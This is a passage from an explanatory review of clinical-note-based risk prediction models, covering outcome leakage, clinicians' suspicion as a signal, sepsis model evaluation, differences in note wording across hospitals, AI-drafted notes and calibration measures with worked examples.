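|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Network's own internal numbers | 0.914 | 0.975 |
| MIMIC-IV | Internal numbers recoded as separate features | 0.836 | 0.997 |
| MIMIC-IV | Simple count of events | 0.864 | 0.945 |
| eICU | Network's own internal numbers | 0.880 | 0.967 |
| eICU | Internal numbers recoded as separate features | 0.871 | 0.998 |
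| eICU | Simple count of events | 0.827 | 0.855 |

Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the high full-stay scores to comfort-care orders, withdrawal of treatment and the laboratory results of dying patients. They mention removing the death entry only for the simple count, so that entry may explain part of the jump in the other rows. The leak also changed which method looked best. The recoded features beat the network's own numbers in both datasets with the full stay, but did worse in both with 48 hours of data. In MIMIC-IV, the 48-hour recoded features also did worse than simply counting events.

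### Is a clinician's suspicion evidence?

Even after removing the obvious leaks, a model can still draw on clinicians' judgement. A doctor who orders an unusual blood test at 3 a.m. is probably worried, and the order predicts trouble even if the result is normal. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, argue that many models get their accuracy this way, by "looking over clinician's shoulders".

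Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could predict death in hospital without vital signs, laboratory results or notes. They used 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals, covering general inpatients and not specifically intensive care. The model had only basic facts about the patient and the admission, and the list of charges from the first calendar day, which shows what staff ordered and did. Its AUROC was 0.89 on stays from the same group of hospitals. A published model that used full records from two hospitals, including notes, had reached 0.95. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model has to beat scores like theirs before anyone can claim that it offers clinicians guidance on individual patients.

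Suppose a doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which rules it out. The model may still predict a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then start looking for a problem again because of a prediction based on their own earlier suspicion.

The model with full records put about 50 in 1,000 pairs of patients in the wrong order, and the model with charges about 110, so the comparison does not prove that full records add little. The two models had different patients, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers also did not link repeat stays by the same person, so some patients may have been in both the training and the test data.

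One argument for using clinicians' judgement is that it is often right. Marafino and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which physicians' own predictions of death in intensive care had an AUROC of 0.85, about as good as a severity score. A later study of physicians' and nurses' predictions for six months after admission found only 0.67, so accuracy depends on what they are predicting. A nurse who has spent twelve hours with a patient may notice weakness or a change in manner that no monitor measures. When that impression is in the notes, a model can combine it with laboratory trends to inform a doctor who has not yet seen the patient. In this view, excluding the impression because a human formed it would make the prediction worse for no good reason.

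Both sides are partly right, and which one matters more depends on the use. For planning beds and staff, it makes no difference whether a forecast comes from physiology or from the doctors' worries, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend their type of model for that purpose. An alarm, however, has to give the team new information. When managers compare units, the judgement in the notes creates a different problem, because staff could write notes that inflate predicted deaths and so make their results look better than they are, as Marafino and colleagues warn.

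Models can also pick up clinicians' behaviour when the notes state no opinion. *ISeeU2*, a model by Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez, predicted death in Boston intensive care patients from nursing notes, and it filled short notes with blank symbols to reach a fixed length. The network mostly treated these blanks as evidence of survival, which is consistent with survivors having shorter notes. That pattern could fail in a unit where nurses write short notes about every patient.

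### Patients whom clinicians had not yet flagged

One way to test whether a model does more than repeat what clinicians already suspect is to check whether it identifies patients at risk before clinicians show any sign of suspicion. Researchers have done this with sepsis models that use structured data, because suspicion of sepsis shows up in the record as orders for blood cultures, a lactate measurement, antibiotics or fluids. They find each patient's first such order, discard every prediction made after it and recalculate the AUROC.

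In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated a sepsis prediction model sold by Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software. They used 77,582 adult stays at the University of Michigan, which had supplied no training data. In 85 per cent of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition. The team also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, basic patient facts and past visits, with no information about orders.

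*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the second version of Epic's model, using 227,091 emergency and inpatient visits at four American health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients.

| Model | AUROC, whole stay | AUROC, before sepsis criteria | AUROC, before clinicians acted |
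|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Simple model without orders, Michigan | not reported | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Epic version 2, four health systems | not reported | 0.82–0.92 | 0.80–0.90 |

The first version of the Epic model looked good only because it was mostly scoring patients whom clinicians were already treating. Without those predictions, it did no better than chance. Part of the drop occurred because the record contains less information early in a stay, and the simple model, which had no access to orders, also fell to about chance. But the simple model's performance dropped less (0.09 against 0.15), which suggests that the Epic model depended more on the clinicians' actions.

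The second version shows that a model can pass. It lost only about 0.02, and its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the health system. However, the alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the orders that the researchers took as signs that clinicians independently suspected sepsis. The definition of sepsis also required both a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated did not count as cases. The study therefore cannot show whether the model would have found patients whom clinicians missed altogether.

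The same test would suit a text-based model that predicts death in intensive care, with the cut-off at the first mention of a treatment limit or a family meeting about prognosis. Neither Marafino and colleagues nor Husmann and colleagues ran it. Notes make the test harder to run than it is for sepsis, because a doctor may write "?sepsis, will watch" hours before ordering anything. If researchers set the cut-off by orders alone, a model could use that written suspicion and still pass, so they would also have to search the notes for the earliest sign of concern.

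### Keeping the answer out of the input

Researchers can block most of these routes through study design. They should first choose a prediction time that staff can identify at the bedside, such as 24 hours after admission to the unit, and fix it before looking at any results. Every patient still in the unit at that time gets a prediction, and the outcome counts only if it happens later. Marafino and colleagues' separate check on patients alive at 24 hours follows the same logic.

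The input should then contain only notes that staff had finalised by that time, based on when the system stored the text. Ramadan and colleagues also ask researchers to state, for each type of data, where its time stamp comes from and why the information would have been available. This matters most for radiology and heart ultrasound reports, because the preliminary and final versions can be hours apart. If the hospital's live system will receive drafts, the test should use drafts too.

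Fixing the prediction time does not remove a comfort-care decision that the family made on the first night. To see how much a model depends on such entries, researchers can delete the sentences that mention them, retrain the model and compare the scores. Searching for a short list of terms is not enough to find these sentences. For example, the second patient's notes in the paper by Husmann and colleagues include a sentence about the family waiting for another son before deciding on "code status and extubation", and the sentence does not contain "dnr". It is safer to have clinicians read a sample of the cleaned notes, and to report results separately for patients with no treatment limit at the prediction time. Deleting the sentences works best as a sensitivity test, because a DNR order can also reflect frailty or a long illness, which a model may have good reason to use.

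Researchers could also change the outcome the model predicts. The guide that gave the ventilator example suggests counting contact with palliative care, transfer to palliative care or death as the event. The model is then scored on predicting the decision before anyone makes it, not on detecting it afterwards. Researchers would still have to exclude patients already receiving palliative care at the prediction time.

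Researchers should split the data by patient, rather than by note or admission, so that no one appears in both the training and test sets. Goodwin and Demner-Fushman did this, and Marafino and colleagues avoided the overlap by keeping only each patient's first intensive care stay. Ramadan and colleagues split by date, so that the test admissions came after the training ones, and then removed from the test set anyone who had appeared in training. That last step excludes the people who return to hospital most often, and a model in real use would have to make predictions for them too.

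## What happens when notes are written differently?

Clinicians can record the same finding in different words. For normal pupils that react to light, some write "PERRL" and others write "pupils equal round and reactive". In *Impact of Different Approaches to Preparing Notes for Analysis*, Mahendra, Luo and Mills (2021) built a model that predicted hospital deaths from word counts in San Francisco intensive care notes, and "pupil" was among the word stems that raised the predicted risk most. They suggest that staff there report on pupils mainly when a patient is barely conscious. If doctors at another hospital spell out the normal finding, "pupil" would be associated with survival there, and the San Francisco model would overestimate the risk for patients with normal pupils.

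### What varies besides the patient

Spelling alone can split one concept into hundreds of terms. *Characteristics of Finnish and Swedish intensive care nursing narratives* reports about 350 versions of "Noradrenalin", a drug that raises blood pressure, in the Finnish notes and about 60 in the Swedish ones. A word-count model that keeps only the thousand most common terms would drop nearly all of these versions. Some abbreviations are also ambiguous. Nurses used "haemod" for both haemodynamics (blood pressure and flow) and haemodialysis (filtering the blood by machine), which imply different things about a patient.

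Style also depends on the author's job and experience. Radiologists tend to write formal, complete sentences and other doctors write fragments, according to *Design considerations for a hierarchical semantic compositional framework*, and a junior doctor may write a longer report with more minor findings. A model such as *ISeeU2*, which linked short notes with survival, would therefore score patients partly by who wrote their notes.

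Much of a note may not be new. One study of 23,630 notes, cited in *Identification of Semantically Similar Sentences in Clinical Notes*, found that clinicians had typed only 18 per cent of the text in a typical note, copied 46 per cent and imported the other 36 per cent. This reuse has grown over time. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that notes at one academic medical centre became 60 per cent longer between 2009 and 2018. By 2018, in 38 of 46 specialties, more than half the text of the median note was identical to the patient's previous one. Copied sentences can also be out of date, so the text given to a model may still describe a patient as intubated a day after staff removed the tube.

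*“Note Bloat” impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks* (2022) tested how redundant text in notes affects neural models on four prediction tasks, using a public hospital database. The redundant text shifted the data and made the predictions worse.

Hospitals also differ in how much they write. Mahendra and colleagues collected the notes from 12 hours before each patient entered intensive care until 24 hours after. San Francisco patients had an average of 7.7 notes of 496 words each, or about 3,800 words in total, and Boston patients had 3.5 notes of 285 words, or about 1,000. A model that accepts 500 words would therefore get half the text on a typical Boston patient and about an eighth on a typical San Francisco one.

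When a note is cut to fit a model's input limit, its layout determines which information is lost. In *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes*, the median note was 1,019 tokens long, so a 512-token limit would keep only about the first half. Many doctors write the patient's account first, then the findings, the assessment and the plan, so the cut could remove the whole plan. A template that opens with a long imported history would push the day's updates past the limit.

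Which notes are available at the time of prediction depends on local routine. The seizure study's researchers also checked MIMIC-III and found that staff had not finalised about 5 per cent of admission notes before the event the mortality model was supposed to predict. They concluded that notes are a poor basis for predicting outcomes in the near future. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez raise a related concern about *ISeeU2*, that other units may not have good nursing notes for many patients.

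### Preparing the text

Researchers can remove some of this variation before the model gets the text. Mahendra and colleagues measured how much that helps. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the notes of 10,000 intensive care patients in San Francisco, then ran the unchanged models on 27,058 in Boston. They used no structured data, so the differences come from the text alone.

They added the steps one at a time. Cleaning removes punctuation, numbers and very common words such as "the". Stemming cuts words to a root, so that "ventilator", "ventilating" and "ventilated" all become "ventil". The weighting is the usual one for word counts, which gives common terms little weight and also limits the effect of templates. In the last version they added two- and three-word phrases.

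| Text preparation | AUROC, San Francisco | AUROC, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Cleaned | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Cleaned and stemmed | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Cleaned, stemmed and weighted | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| The same, with phrases | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Cleaning and stemming the text made no difference in San Francisco but raised the AUROC in Boston by 0.05, a benefit that a team testing only in San Francisco would have missed. Phrases gave the best AUROC in San Francisco but one 0.03 lower than single words in Boston. That gap is unlikely to be chance, because the Boston data included nearly 3,000 deaths. The most likely reason is that phrases vary more between hospitals than single words do.

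Even the best version scored 0.06 lower when tested at the other hospital. Differences in writing are only one possible cause, because almost 40 per cent of the San Francisco patients were in a neurological unit, a category missing from the Boston data, and words such as "pupil" matter most for those patients. But every row of the table covers the same patients, so the rise from 0.72 to 0.83 in Boston can only come from how the researchers handled the text. This is the clearest evidence from intensive care that wording affects whether a model transfers. The scores may all be somewhat too high, because the team kept patients who died within the first 24 hours and the word "death" was a predictor in every model.

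### One model, four New York hospitals

Neural language models should cope better with variation in wording, because they learn that different words can have similar meanings. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, tested one called ClinicLLM at four hospitals in one New York health system. They had pretrained it on 7.2 million notes from that system. It used the first 512 tokens of the admission note to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The patients were general admissions, not specifically intensive care, and the model predicted readmission rather than death.

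The team fine-tuned the model on notes from all four hospitals and tested it on new patients admitted in the second half of 2021, after the training period. This temporal validation is an easier test than external validation because each hospital had supplied some of the training notes.

| Hospital | Training notes | AUROC, trained on all four hospitals | AUROC, trained on own notes only |
|---|---|---|---|
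| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 |

At Hospital 4 the shared model's AUROC was 0.51, barely better than guessing, and training on that hospital's own notes raised it only to 0.572. If Hospital 4 supplied the same share of the later notes as of the training notes, these scores come from about 440 notes and some 60 readmissions, and could easily be off by 0.05 or more. Still, a model with a true AUROC near 0.73 would be very unlikely to score 0.51 on a sample of that size.

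At hospital 4, the model scored much higher, 0.709, on held-out notes from the same years as the training notes. Its poor later result there therefore had less to do with the hospital than with the later period or the new patients. Those two causes are hard to separate because the later test used only new patients, whereas Rahman and colleagues split the earlier notes at random, so patients with notes in both the training and test sets may have inflated the earlier score.

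Rahman and colleagues list sample size, patients' age, number of chronic illnesses and note length as factors in poor transfer. Sample size clearly matters, since scores rose steeply between 100 and 1,000 training notes, but it cannot be the only factor, because Hospital 1 still scored higher than Hospital 2 when both supplied the same number of notes. The model also did worse for older and sicker patients. The evidence for note length is weaker. The researchers sorted the notes into four clusters of similar text and found that age, illness and word count best distinguished the clusters, but these differences do not show why the predictions fail.

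Unfamiliar wording does not explain the collapse at Hospital 4 either. The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict hidden words in a text more easily. Median perplexity on the later notes was between 2.97 and 3.07 at all four hospitals, and 3.01 at Hospital 4. Something else about Hospital 4's patients or practice probably changed. Adding similar notes from the other hospitals to its training data did not improve predictions for later patients, and the AUROC fell to 0.500.

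### Same topics, different phrases

An Australian comparison gives more direct evidence on wording. In *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*, Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026) tested a model that earlier researchers had trained on emergency department triage notes at the Royal Melbourne Hospital. The model used word weights to detect whether self-harm was the reason for the current visit, not to forecast future events. Its AUPRC fell from 0.85 to 0.78 on notes from Latrobe Regional Health, which serves the rural Gippsland region. A rarer outcome cannot explain the fall, because self-harm was slightly more common in Gippsland (1.7 per cent of notes against 1.4), which would, if anything, raise the AUPRC.

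Chen and colleagues then compared the hospitals' vocabulary by averaging the word weights at each hospital and measuring the similarity of the two averages. A similarity of 1 means that the hospitals use terms in the same proportions, and 0 means that they have no terms in common. The similarity was 0.82 for single words, 0.63 for two-word phrases and 0.47 for three-word phrases. The lower similarity for phrases is consistent with the San Francisco model's results, which also transferred worse with phrases.

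The topics overlapped far more. Software that groups notes by meaning found 74 topics in the Melbourne self-harm notes and 30 in the Gippsland ones. Most were methods of self-harm, such as overdoses of particular drugs. Every Gippsland topic had a close match in Melbourne, but ten Melbourne topics, many of them about psychiatric illness and overdoses, had no match in Gippsland.

Some differences in wording reflect differences in care. Melbourne had a mental health team in its emergency department, and "recent social stressors" was a useful phrase in its notes. In Gippsland, the useful phrases included "biba with police" (brought in by ambulance with police). A model that relies on such phrases has partly learned how a hospital organises its work. The study did not test whether the wording caused the fall in AUPRC, and annotators may have applied the definition of self-harm differently at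 the two sites. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models might transfer better if the differences are mostly in word choice, but they did not test one.

### Rewording notes on purpose

Comparisons between hospitals always involve differences in both wording and patients. Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by rewriting the same patient's note.

*RetiJev* (2026), a study of small language models for eye clinics, tested whether rewording clinical notes changed how well models graded the severity of eye disease. A language model had written the original notes from structured cases, in standard wording. A small model trained on those notes answered 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 83.0 per cent when the model that wrote the notes paraphrased them, and to 78.1 per cent when a different language model did. Two models with no training on these notes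 lost at most four points. Adding one paraphrase of each case to the training data raised accuracy to 99.5 and 97.4 per cent on the two kinds of reworded note. The task was grading, not risk prediction, but the results show that a high score on familiar wording can hide a dependence on that wording.

In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small language models rephrase 4.6 million intensive care notes from the Boston databases, then trained and tested classifiers on the rewritten text. The classifiers predicted death in hospital from notes available a day after admission to intensive care about as well as with the original notes, and the difference was within the margin of error. Readmission predictions were also about as good, even after the models had rephrased their own output five times.

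The rewritten notes had nevertheless lost a lot of detail. In a small sample, between 59 and 81 per cent of the facts survived, depending on the language model, and for notes over 2,000 words one model kept only 31 per cent. Terms for medical devices were often among the missing details, which matters in intensive care, where knowing that a patient is on a breathing machine helps in judging their condition. The models also confused blood pressure values with breathing rates. Predicting death apparently needs only the broad picture, but assigning diagnosis codes depends on the details and became clearly less accurate.

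This is reassuring for a hospital that rewrites all its notes and retrains the model on them. A hospital that starts using AI for its notes will usually keep its old model. The team deliberately did not train on clinicians' notes and test on rewritten ones, because differences in style would have affected the result, but the eye-clinic model failed under those conditions.

### Notes drafted by AI

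Hospitals already use ambient scribes, which record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft a note for the clinician to edit and sign. One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). Most intensive care models were trained on the Boston notes, which people wrote in 2019 or earlier without such tools.

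Studies disagree on whether AI scribes make notes longer. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, emergency notes were 690 characters shorter with a scribe, after adjustment for differences between visits. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found longer notes in its own emergency departments. *Ambient scribe in general practice* reports that notes were longer in most sections but recorded fewer symptoms. The software often left out physical examination findings because doctors had not said them aloud, and its summaries were worse when patients switched between languages. Clinicians also edit the drafts, which one interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* called "too wordy and paragraphy". The final text therefore depends on the product and on how much each doctor edits the draft.

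The best evidence on wording comes from Li, Zhou and Blackley (2026), who compared 6,026 outpatient notes at Mass General Brigham from before and after clinicians adopted one of two AI scribes. They matched notes by clinician so that differences between doctors' habits would not affect the comparison. In the history of the present illness, the AI-assisted notes were longer, with longer sentences, fewer ambiguous words and more predictable wording (lower perplexity). The assessment and plan changed less. The size of the changes depended on the vendor, so a hospital that switches products could change its notes again.

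More predictable text might help a risk model if the content stayed the same, but the content changes too. In a test at the US Veterans Health Administration, notes by clinicians scored higher than those from 11 AI scribes for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, cite that test and argue that the larger risk comes after a clinician signs the note. If the AI's draft leaves out that a patient was short of breath, the reviewing clinician may not notice, because nothing marks the gap. Later notes, referrals and AI tools then build on the incomplete version. A risk model cannot tell whether the patient didn't have the symptom or the note left it out.

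AI drafts can also make similar patients look sicker. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) covers 20,302 notes from annual check-ups, matched on patients' characteristics. A language model rated the psychiatric symptoms in each note, and its ratings were higher for notes by AI scribes than for those by human scribes or by doctors alone. Yet doctors were less likely to record a new diagnosis, referral or antidepressant after AI-scribed visits than after visits in the same period without a scribe (adjusted odds ratio 0.83). The patients may have been no sicker, and the software may have recorded complaints that a doctor would have left out. The study comes close to measuring how authorship shifts a score that software derives from text, though it scored symptoms rather than future risk.

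AI-written text in a patient's record can affect other AI systems that later use the record. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted AI summaries of earlier notes into the records of 300 Boston patients from MIMIC-III and had other language models write an account of each hospital stay. The accounts became slightly but consistently worse as the share of AI summaries grew. Copied human text of the same length and notes that AI had reworded without changing their content did little harm, so the damage came from what the summaries contained or left out.

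In a second experiment, the team added a diagnosis that the record did not support, worded as a possibility. When the added diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, the main model repeated it in about 25 per cent of its accounts, nearly always as a possibility. Standard quality scores did not reflect the change. A clinician checked 24 cases and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were truly unsupported. The model had repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

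As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of how AI-written notes change the predictions of a risk model trained on clinicians' notes, in any setting. The studies of AI scribes come from clinics, general practice and emergency departments, where most patients can talk. Many intensive care patients are sedated or on a ventilator, and much of a nursing note describes hours of observation that nobody spoke aloud, so the effects there could differ in size or kind. A hospital with a text-based model could measure the effect by keeping both the clinician's own note and the AI draft for a few hundred patients and running the unchanged model on each. It would need to do this before switching to AI-written notes, and keep monitoring afterwards as the software changes.

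## Can the predicted percentage be believed?

Halving every predicted risk would not change the ranking of patients, so the AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor who would have told a family "30 per cent" would now tell them "15 per cent". Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, therefore needs its own measures.

### How to measure calibration

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 intensive care patients one of three risks of dying in hospital, and 90 of them die:

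| Predicted risk | Patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 35 | 21 | 3% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 24 | 12% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 135 | 90 | 9% |

A calibration curve plots observed risk against predicted risk, so the points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Here all the points lie below the diagonal, because the model overestimates risk at every level.

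Calibration-in-the-large compares the averages, here a predicted 13.5 per cent and an observed 9 per cent. Researchers usually express the gap in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 20 per cent is odds of 0.25. They find the number a that makes the total number of predicted deaths correct in this equation:

log odds of death = a + log odds from the model

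A negative a means that the model overestimates risk. Here a is −0.58, which amounts to multiplying every patient's odds by 0.56.

The calibration slope, b, measures whether the predictions are too spread out or too close together:

log odds of death = a + b × log odds from the model

The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the model exaggerates the differences between high-risk and low-risk patients. In the example the slope is about 0.98, so the predictions have nearly the right spread, but they are too high throughout.

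Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed risk. Researchers sort patients into groups by predicted risk, take the gap in each group and weight it by the group's share of patients:

ECE = 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.045

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the number of groups used to calculate it. A model can also have an ECE of zero without distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones. This happens if it gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 9 per cent and 90 of them have the predicted outcome.

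The Brier score is the average of (predicted risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for death and 0 for survival. Lower is better, and the score reflects both ranking and calibration. In the example it is 0.070. Predicting the 9% death rate for every patient would score 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.082, so the model does better than a constant guess even though its percentages are too high. Brier scores from units with different death rates are not comparable, because the score of a constant guess changes with the death rate.

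Many medical papers rely on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead. It sorts patients into groups, usually ten, and adds up the squared gaps between predicted and actual deaths, dividing each by the variation expected from chance. A p-value above 0.05 means chance could explain the gaps, and papers often report this as good calibration. But a small study will often get that result even if the model's predictions are badly wrong. In the example, the test statistic is 23 and p is below 0.0001. With the same percentages in 100 patients, the statistic would be 2.3 and p about 0.5.

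*Development and validation of a LASSO-based predictive model for inadvertent hypothermia* used intensive care patients at a second centre to test a model that predicts accidental low body temperature. The paper describes the calibration as good, partly because a calibration test gave p = 0.071. The same gaps between predicted and observed risk in twice as many patients would have given a p-value below 0.001. The paper's calibration curve is better evidence than the p-value.

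### Good ranking, wrong percentages

The notes-only models of Mamandipoor and colleagues ranked patients well but gave poorly calibrated percentages. On held-out Boston patients, their AUROC for death in hospital was 0.859 in MIMIC-III and 0.819 in MIMIC-IV. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.136 and 0.215. About 7 and 6 per cent of patients died, so giving every patient the average risk would have scored better, at about 0.07 and 0.06.

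The abstract of that paper also reports that the Brier score improved from 0.37 to 0.17 when the team added notes and X-rays, in patients who had both. In that group 9 per cent died, so guessing 9 per cent for every patient would have scored 0.08.

### When death is more or less common than in the training hospital

A model's percentages partly reflect how common death was at the hospital that supplied the training data. Bayes' rule gives a correction for a unit with a different death rate:

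new odds = old odds × (odds of death in the new unit ÷ odds of death in the training unit)

Suppose a model learned from a unit where 10 per cent of patients die, and it gives a patient a 30 per cent risk of death, which is odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43. Adjusting for another unit's death rate means multiplying these odds by the ratio of that unit's overall odds of death to the original unit's, which are 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111. In a unit where 5 per cent die, the ratio is 0.053 ÷ 0.111 = 0.47, so the patient's odds fall to 0.20 and the risk to about 17 per cent. In a unit where 20 per cent die, the ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.111 = 2.25, so the odds rise to 0.96 and the risk to 49 per cent.

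This correction is valid if patients who die have similar notes in both units, and so do patients who survive. A phrase in a note is then equally strong evidence in both units, and only the starting odds of death differ. Sensitivity and specificity also stay the same. If they are 80 and 85 per cent respectively, 22 per cent of flags are correct in a unit where 5 per cent of patients die, and 57 per cent are correct where 20 per cent die.

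The correction is wrong if the new unit has sicker patients but the risk for any given note is unchanged. Suppose that in each of two units, 30 per cent of patients whose notes mention shock die, as do 5 per cent of the others. In the first unit, 20 per cent of patients have notes that mention shock, so 10 per cent of all patients die. In the second, 60 per cent do, so 20 per cent of all patients die. The original predictions of 30 and 5 per cent are still right in the second unit, but the correction would raise them to 49 and 11 per cent. The model would then predict about 34 deaths per 100 patients when only 20 occur. If every patient whose notes mention shock were flagged, 30 per cent of the flagged patients would die in both units.

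A hospital can often tell which situation it is in by comparing the model's average uncorrected prediction with the local death rate. In the shock example, the average prediction in the second unit is 20 per cent because the model receives notes about sicker patients. If instead notes about patients who die looked the same in both units, and so did notes about survivors, the average prediction would be about 11 per cent in a unit where 20 per cent die.

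Real units probably differ in both ways at once, and the better assumption depends on the outcome. Sepsis is already present when a nurse describes its signs, so notes about septic patients may be similar in many hospitals. Death comes after the notes are written, and a unit may have a higher death rate simply because it admits sicker patients, so correcting a mortality model by the death rate alone is risky.

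### Why balanced training inflates risk

Deaths are rare, so some teams train their models on deaths and survivors in roughly equal numbers. The model then predicts risk as if half of all patients die. If 10 per cent actually die, the odds of death it predicts are about nine times too high. A patient with a true risk of 10 per cent gets a prediction of 50 per cent, and one with a true risk of 30 per cent gets 79 per cent. The correction formula works well here, because choosing patients by outcome changes the proportion of deaths in the training data but not what the notes of survivors or of patients who died look like.

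Weighting the training errors, so that a mistake about a death counts several times as much as one about a survivor, has the same effect. Mamandipoor and colleagues used balanced sampling and weighted errors together, which can correct twice for the rarity of deaths. This probably explains much of their poor Brier scores. Neither technique is a problem for a model that only has to rank patients, but a hospital should not show clinicians the raw output of a model trained with either one as a percentage.

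### Repairing the percentages

Recalibration leaves the model alone and adjusts its output to match the outcomes of local patients. It requires the unchanged model's predictions for patients who were not in the training data, and a record of who died. Three methods are common:

| Method | What it fits | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept updating | One number, a, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor | Least: enough deaths to estimate the average risk |
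| Platt scaling | Two numbers, a and the slope b | More: deaths among both low-risk and high-risk patients |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase from predicted to observed risk that never goes down | Most: enough deaths at every level of risk |

Even intercept updating needs a fair number of deaths. In the example with 1,000 patients and 90 deaths, the 95 per cent range for the correct odds factor is about 0.44 to 0.71. With 100 patients and nine deaths, it would be 0.26 to 1.2. That range includes 1, so the hospital could not be sure whether the model overestimated risk.

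Isotonic regression can correct errors of any shape, as long as observed risk rises with predicted risk. When a group with a higher predicted risk has a lower death rate than the group below it, the method merges them and gives everyone in both the same risk. This can reduce the model's ability to rank patients by risk.

Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, predicted in-hospital death for MIMIC-III patients from vital signs and notes from the first 48 hours, and tested on other patients from the same Boston hospital. Their notes-only model had an AUROC of 0.876, but its predicted odds of death were roughly four times too high, and its Brier score of 0.105 was slightly worse than giving every patient the same risk. Recalibrating the model with isotonic regression, fitted on 2,435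 patients, lowered the Brier score on the test patients to 0.072 and barely changed the AUROC, but it also lowered the AUPRC from 0.526 to 0.473.

Recalibration cannot correct a model's poor ranking of patients, because all three methods keep the patients in the same order apart from ties. It also cannot correct errors that differ between types of patient with the same predicted risk.

### Calibration within one hospital

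Most of the calibration evidence for models that use notes comes from the hospital where they were trained. Bakumenko and colleagues used logistic regression to combine their notes model with a vital-signs model. The combined model was well calibrated without further adjustment (slope 0.98, Brier score 0.067).

They also report an ECE of 0.133 for this combined model, which would mean that predicted and observed death rates differ by 13 percentage points on average. That is hard to reconcile with their other results. When they split the test patients into three groups by whether the notes and the vital signs agreed, the predicted and observed rates differed by 0.6, 3.2 and 0.5 points. They may have calculated the ECE in an unusual way, so it is not a good basis for comparison with other papers.

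*Early-Horizon Multimodal ICU Mortality Prediction Without Retraining* used the same kind of model, also on MIMIC-III. The researchers trained it on the first 48 hours of data and applied it unchanged at 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours. At six hours, the AUROC was 0.777 and the ECE was 0.038. The notes' median contribution to the prediction fell from 49 per cent at six hours to 37 per cent at 48 hours.

An ECE of 0.038 at six hours is encouraging, but if about 11 per cent of patients died, as in the test by Bakumenko and colleagues, a gap of 3.8 percentage points is about a third of the average risk. The six-hour test also changed only the hour of prediction, not the hospital, its style of notes or its death rate.

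In *GRACE-ICU*, Liu and colleagues also drew calibration curves for their external validation, but the abstract does not describe how close the curves were to the diagonal.

### Calibration at other hospitals

The more detailed evidence from other hospitals comes from models that use only structured data. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, used balanced sampling of Boston patients to train a neural network on vital signs and laboratory results from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The model represents each patient's measurements as a network of linked points and predicts death in hospital after those 48 hours. They then applied it unchanged to 54,696 stays at 205 other American hospitals in the eICU database.

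The AUROC in eICU was 0.809. The raw Brier score was 0.174, worse than the 0.105 from predicting the same risk for every patient, as expected after balanced training. Uddin and colleagues applied Platt scaling, fitted on Boston patients, and the eICU Brier score fell to 0.088. The severity score APACHE IVa had a Brier score of 0.097 on the slightly smaller group of patients for whom it was available.

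Recalibration on Boston data removed the inflation from training, but not the difference between hospitals. The calibration slope was then between 0.90 and 0.98 on Boston test patients, but 0.72 in eICU. If the model gives one patient a risk of 50 per cent and another 5 per cent, the first patient's predicted odds of dying are 19 times the second's. With a slope of 0.72, the real ratio is only about 8. Uddin and colleagues conclude that a new hospital would have to recalibrate the model on its own patients before using it.

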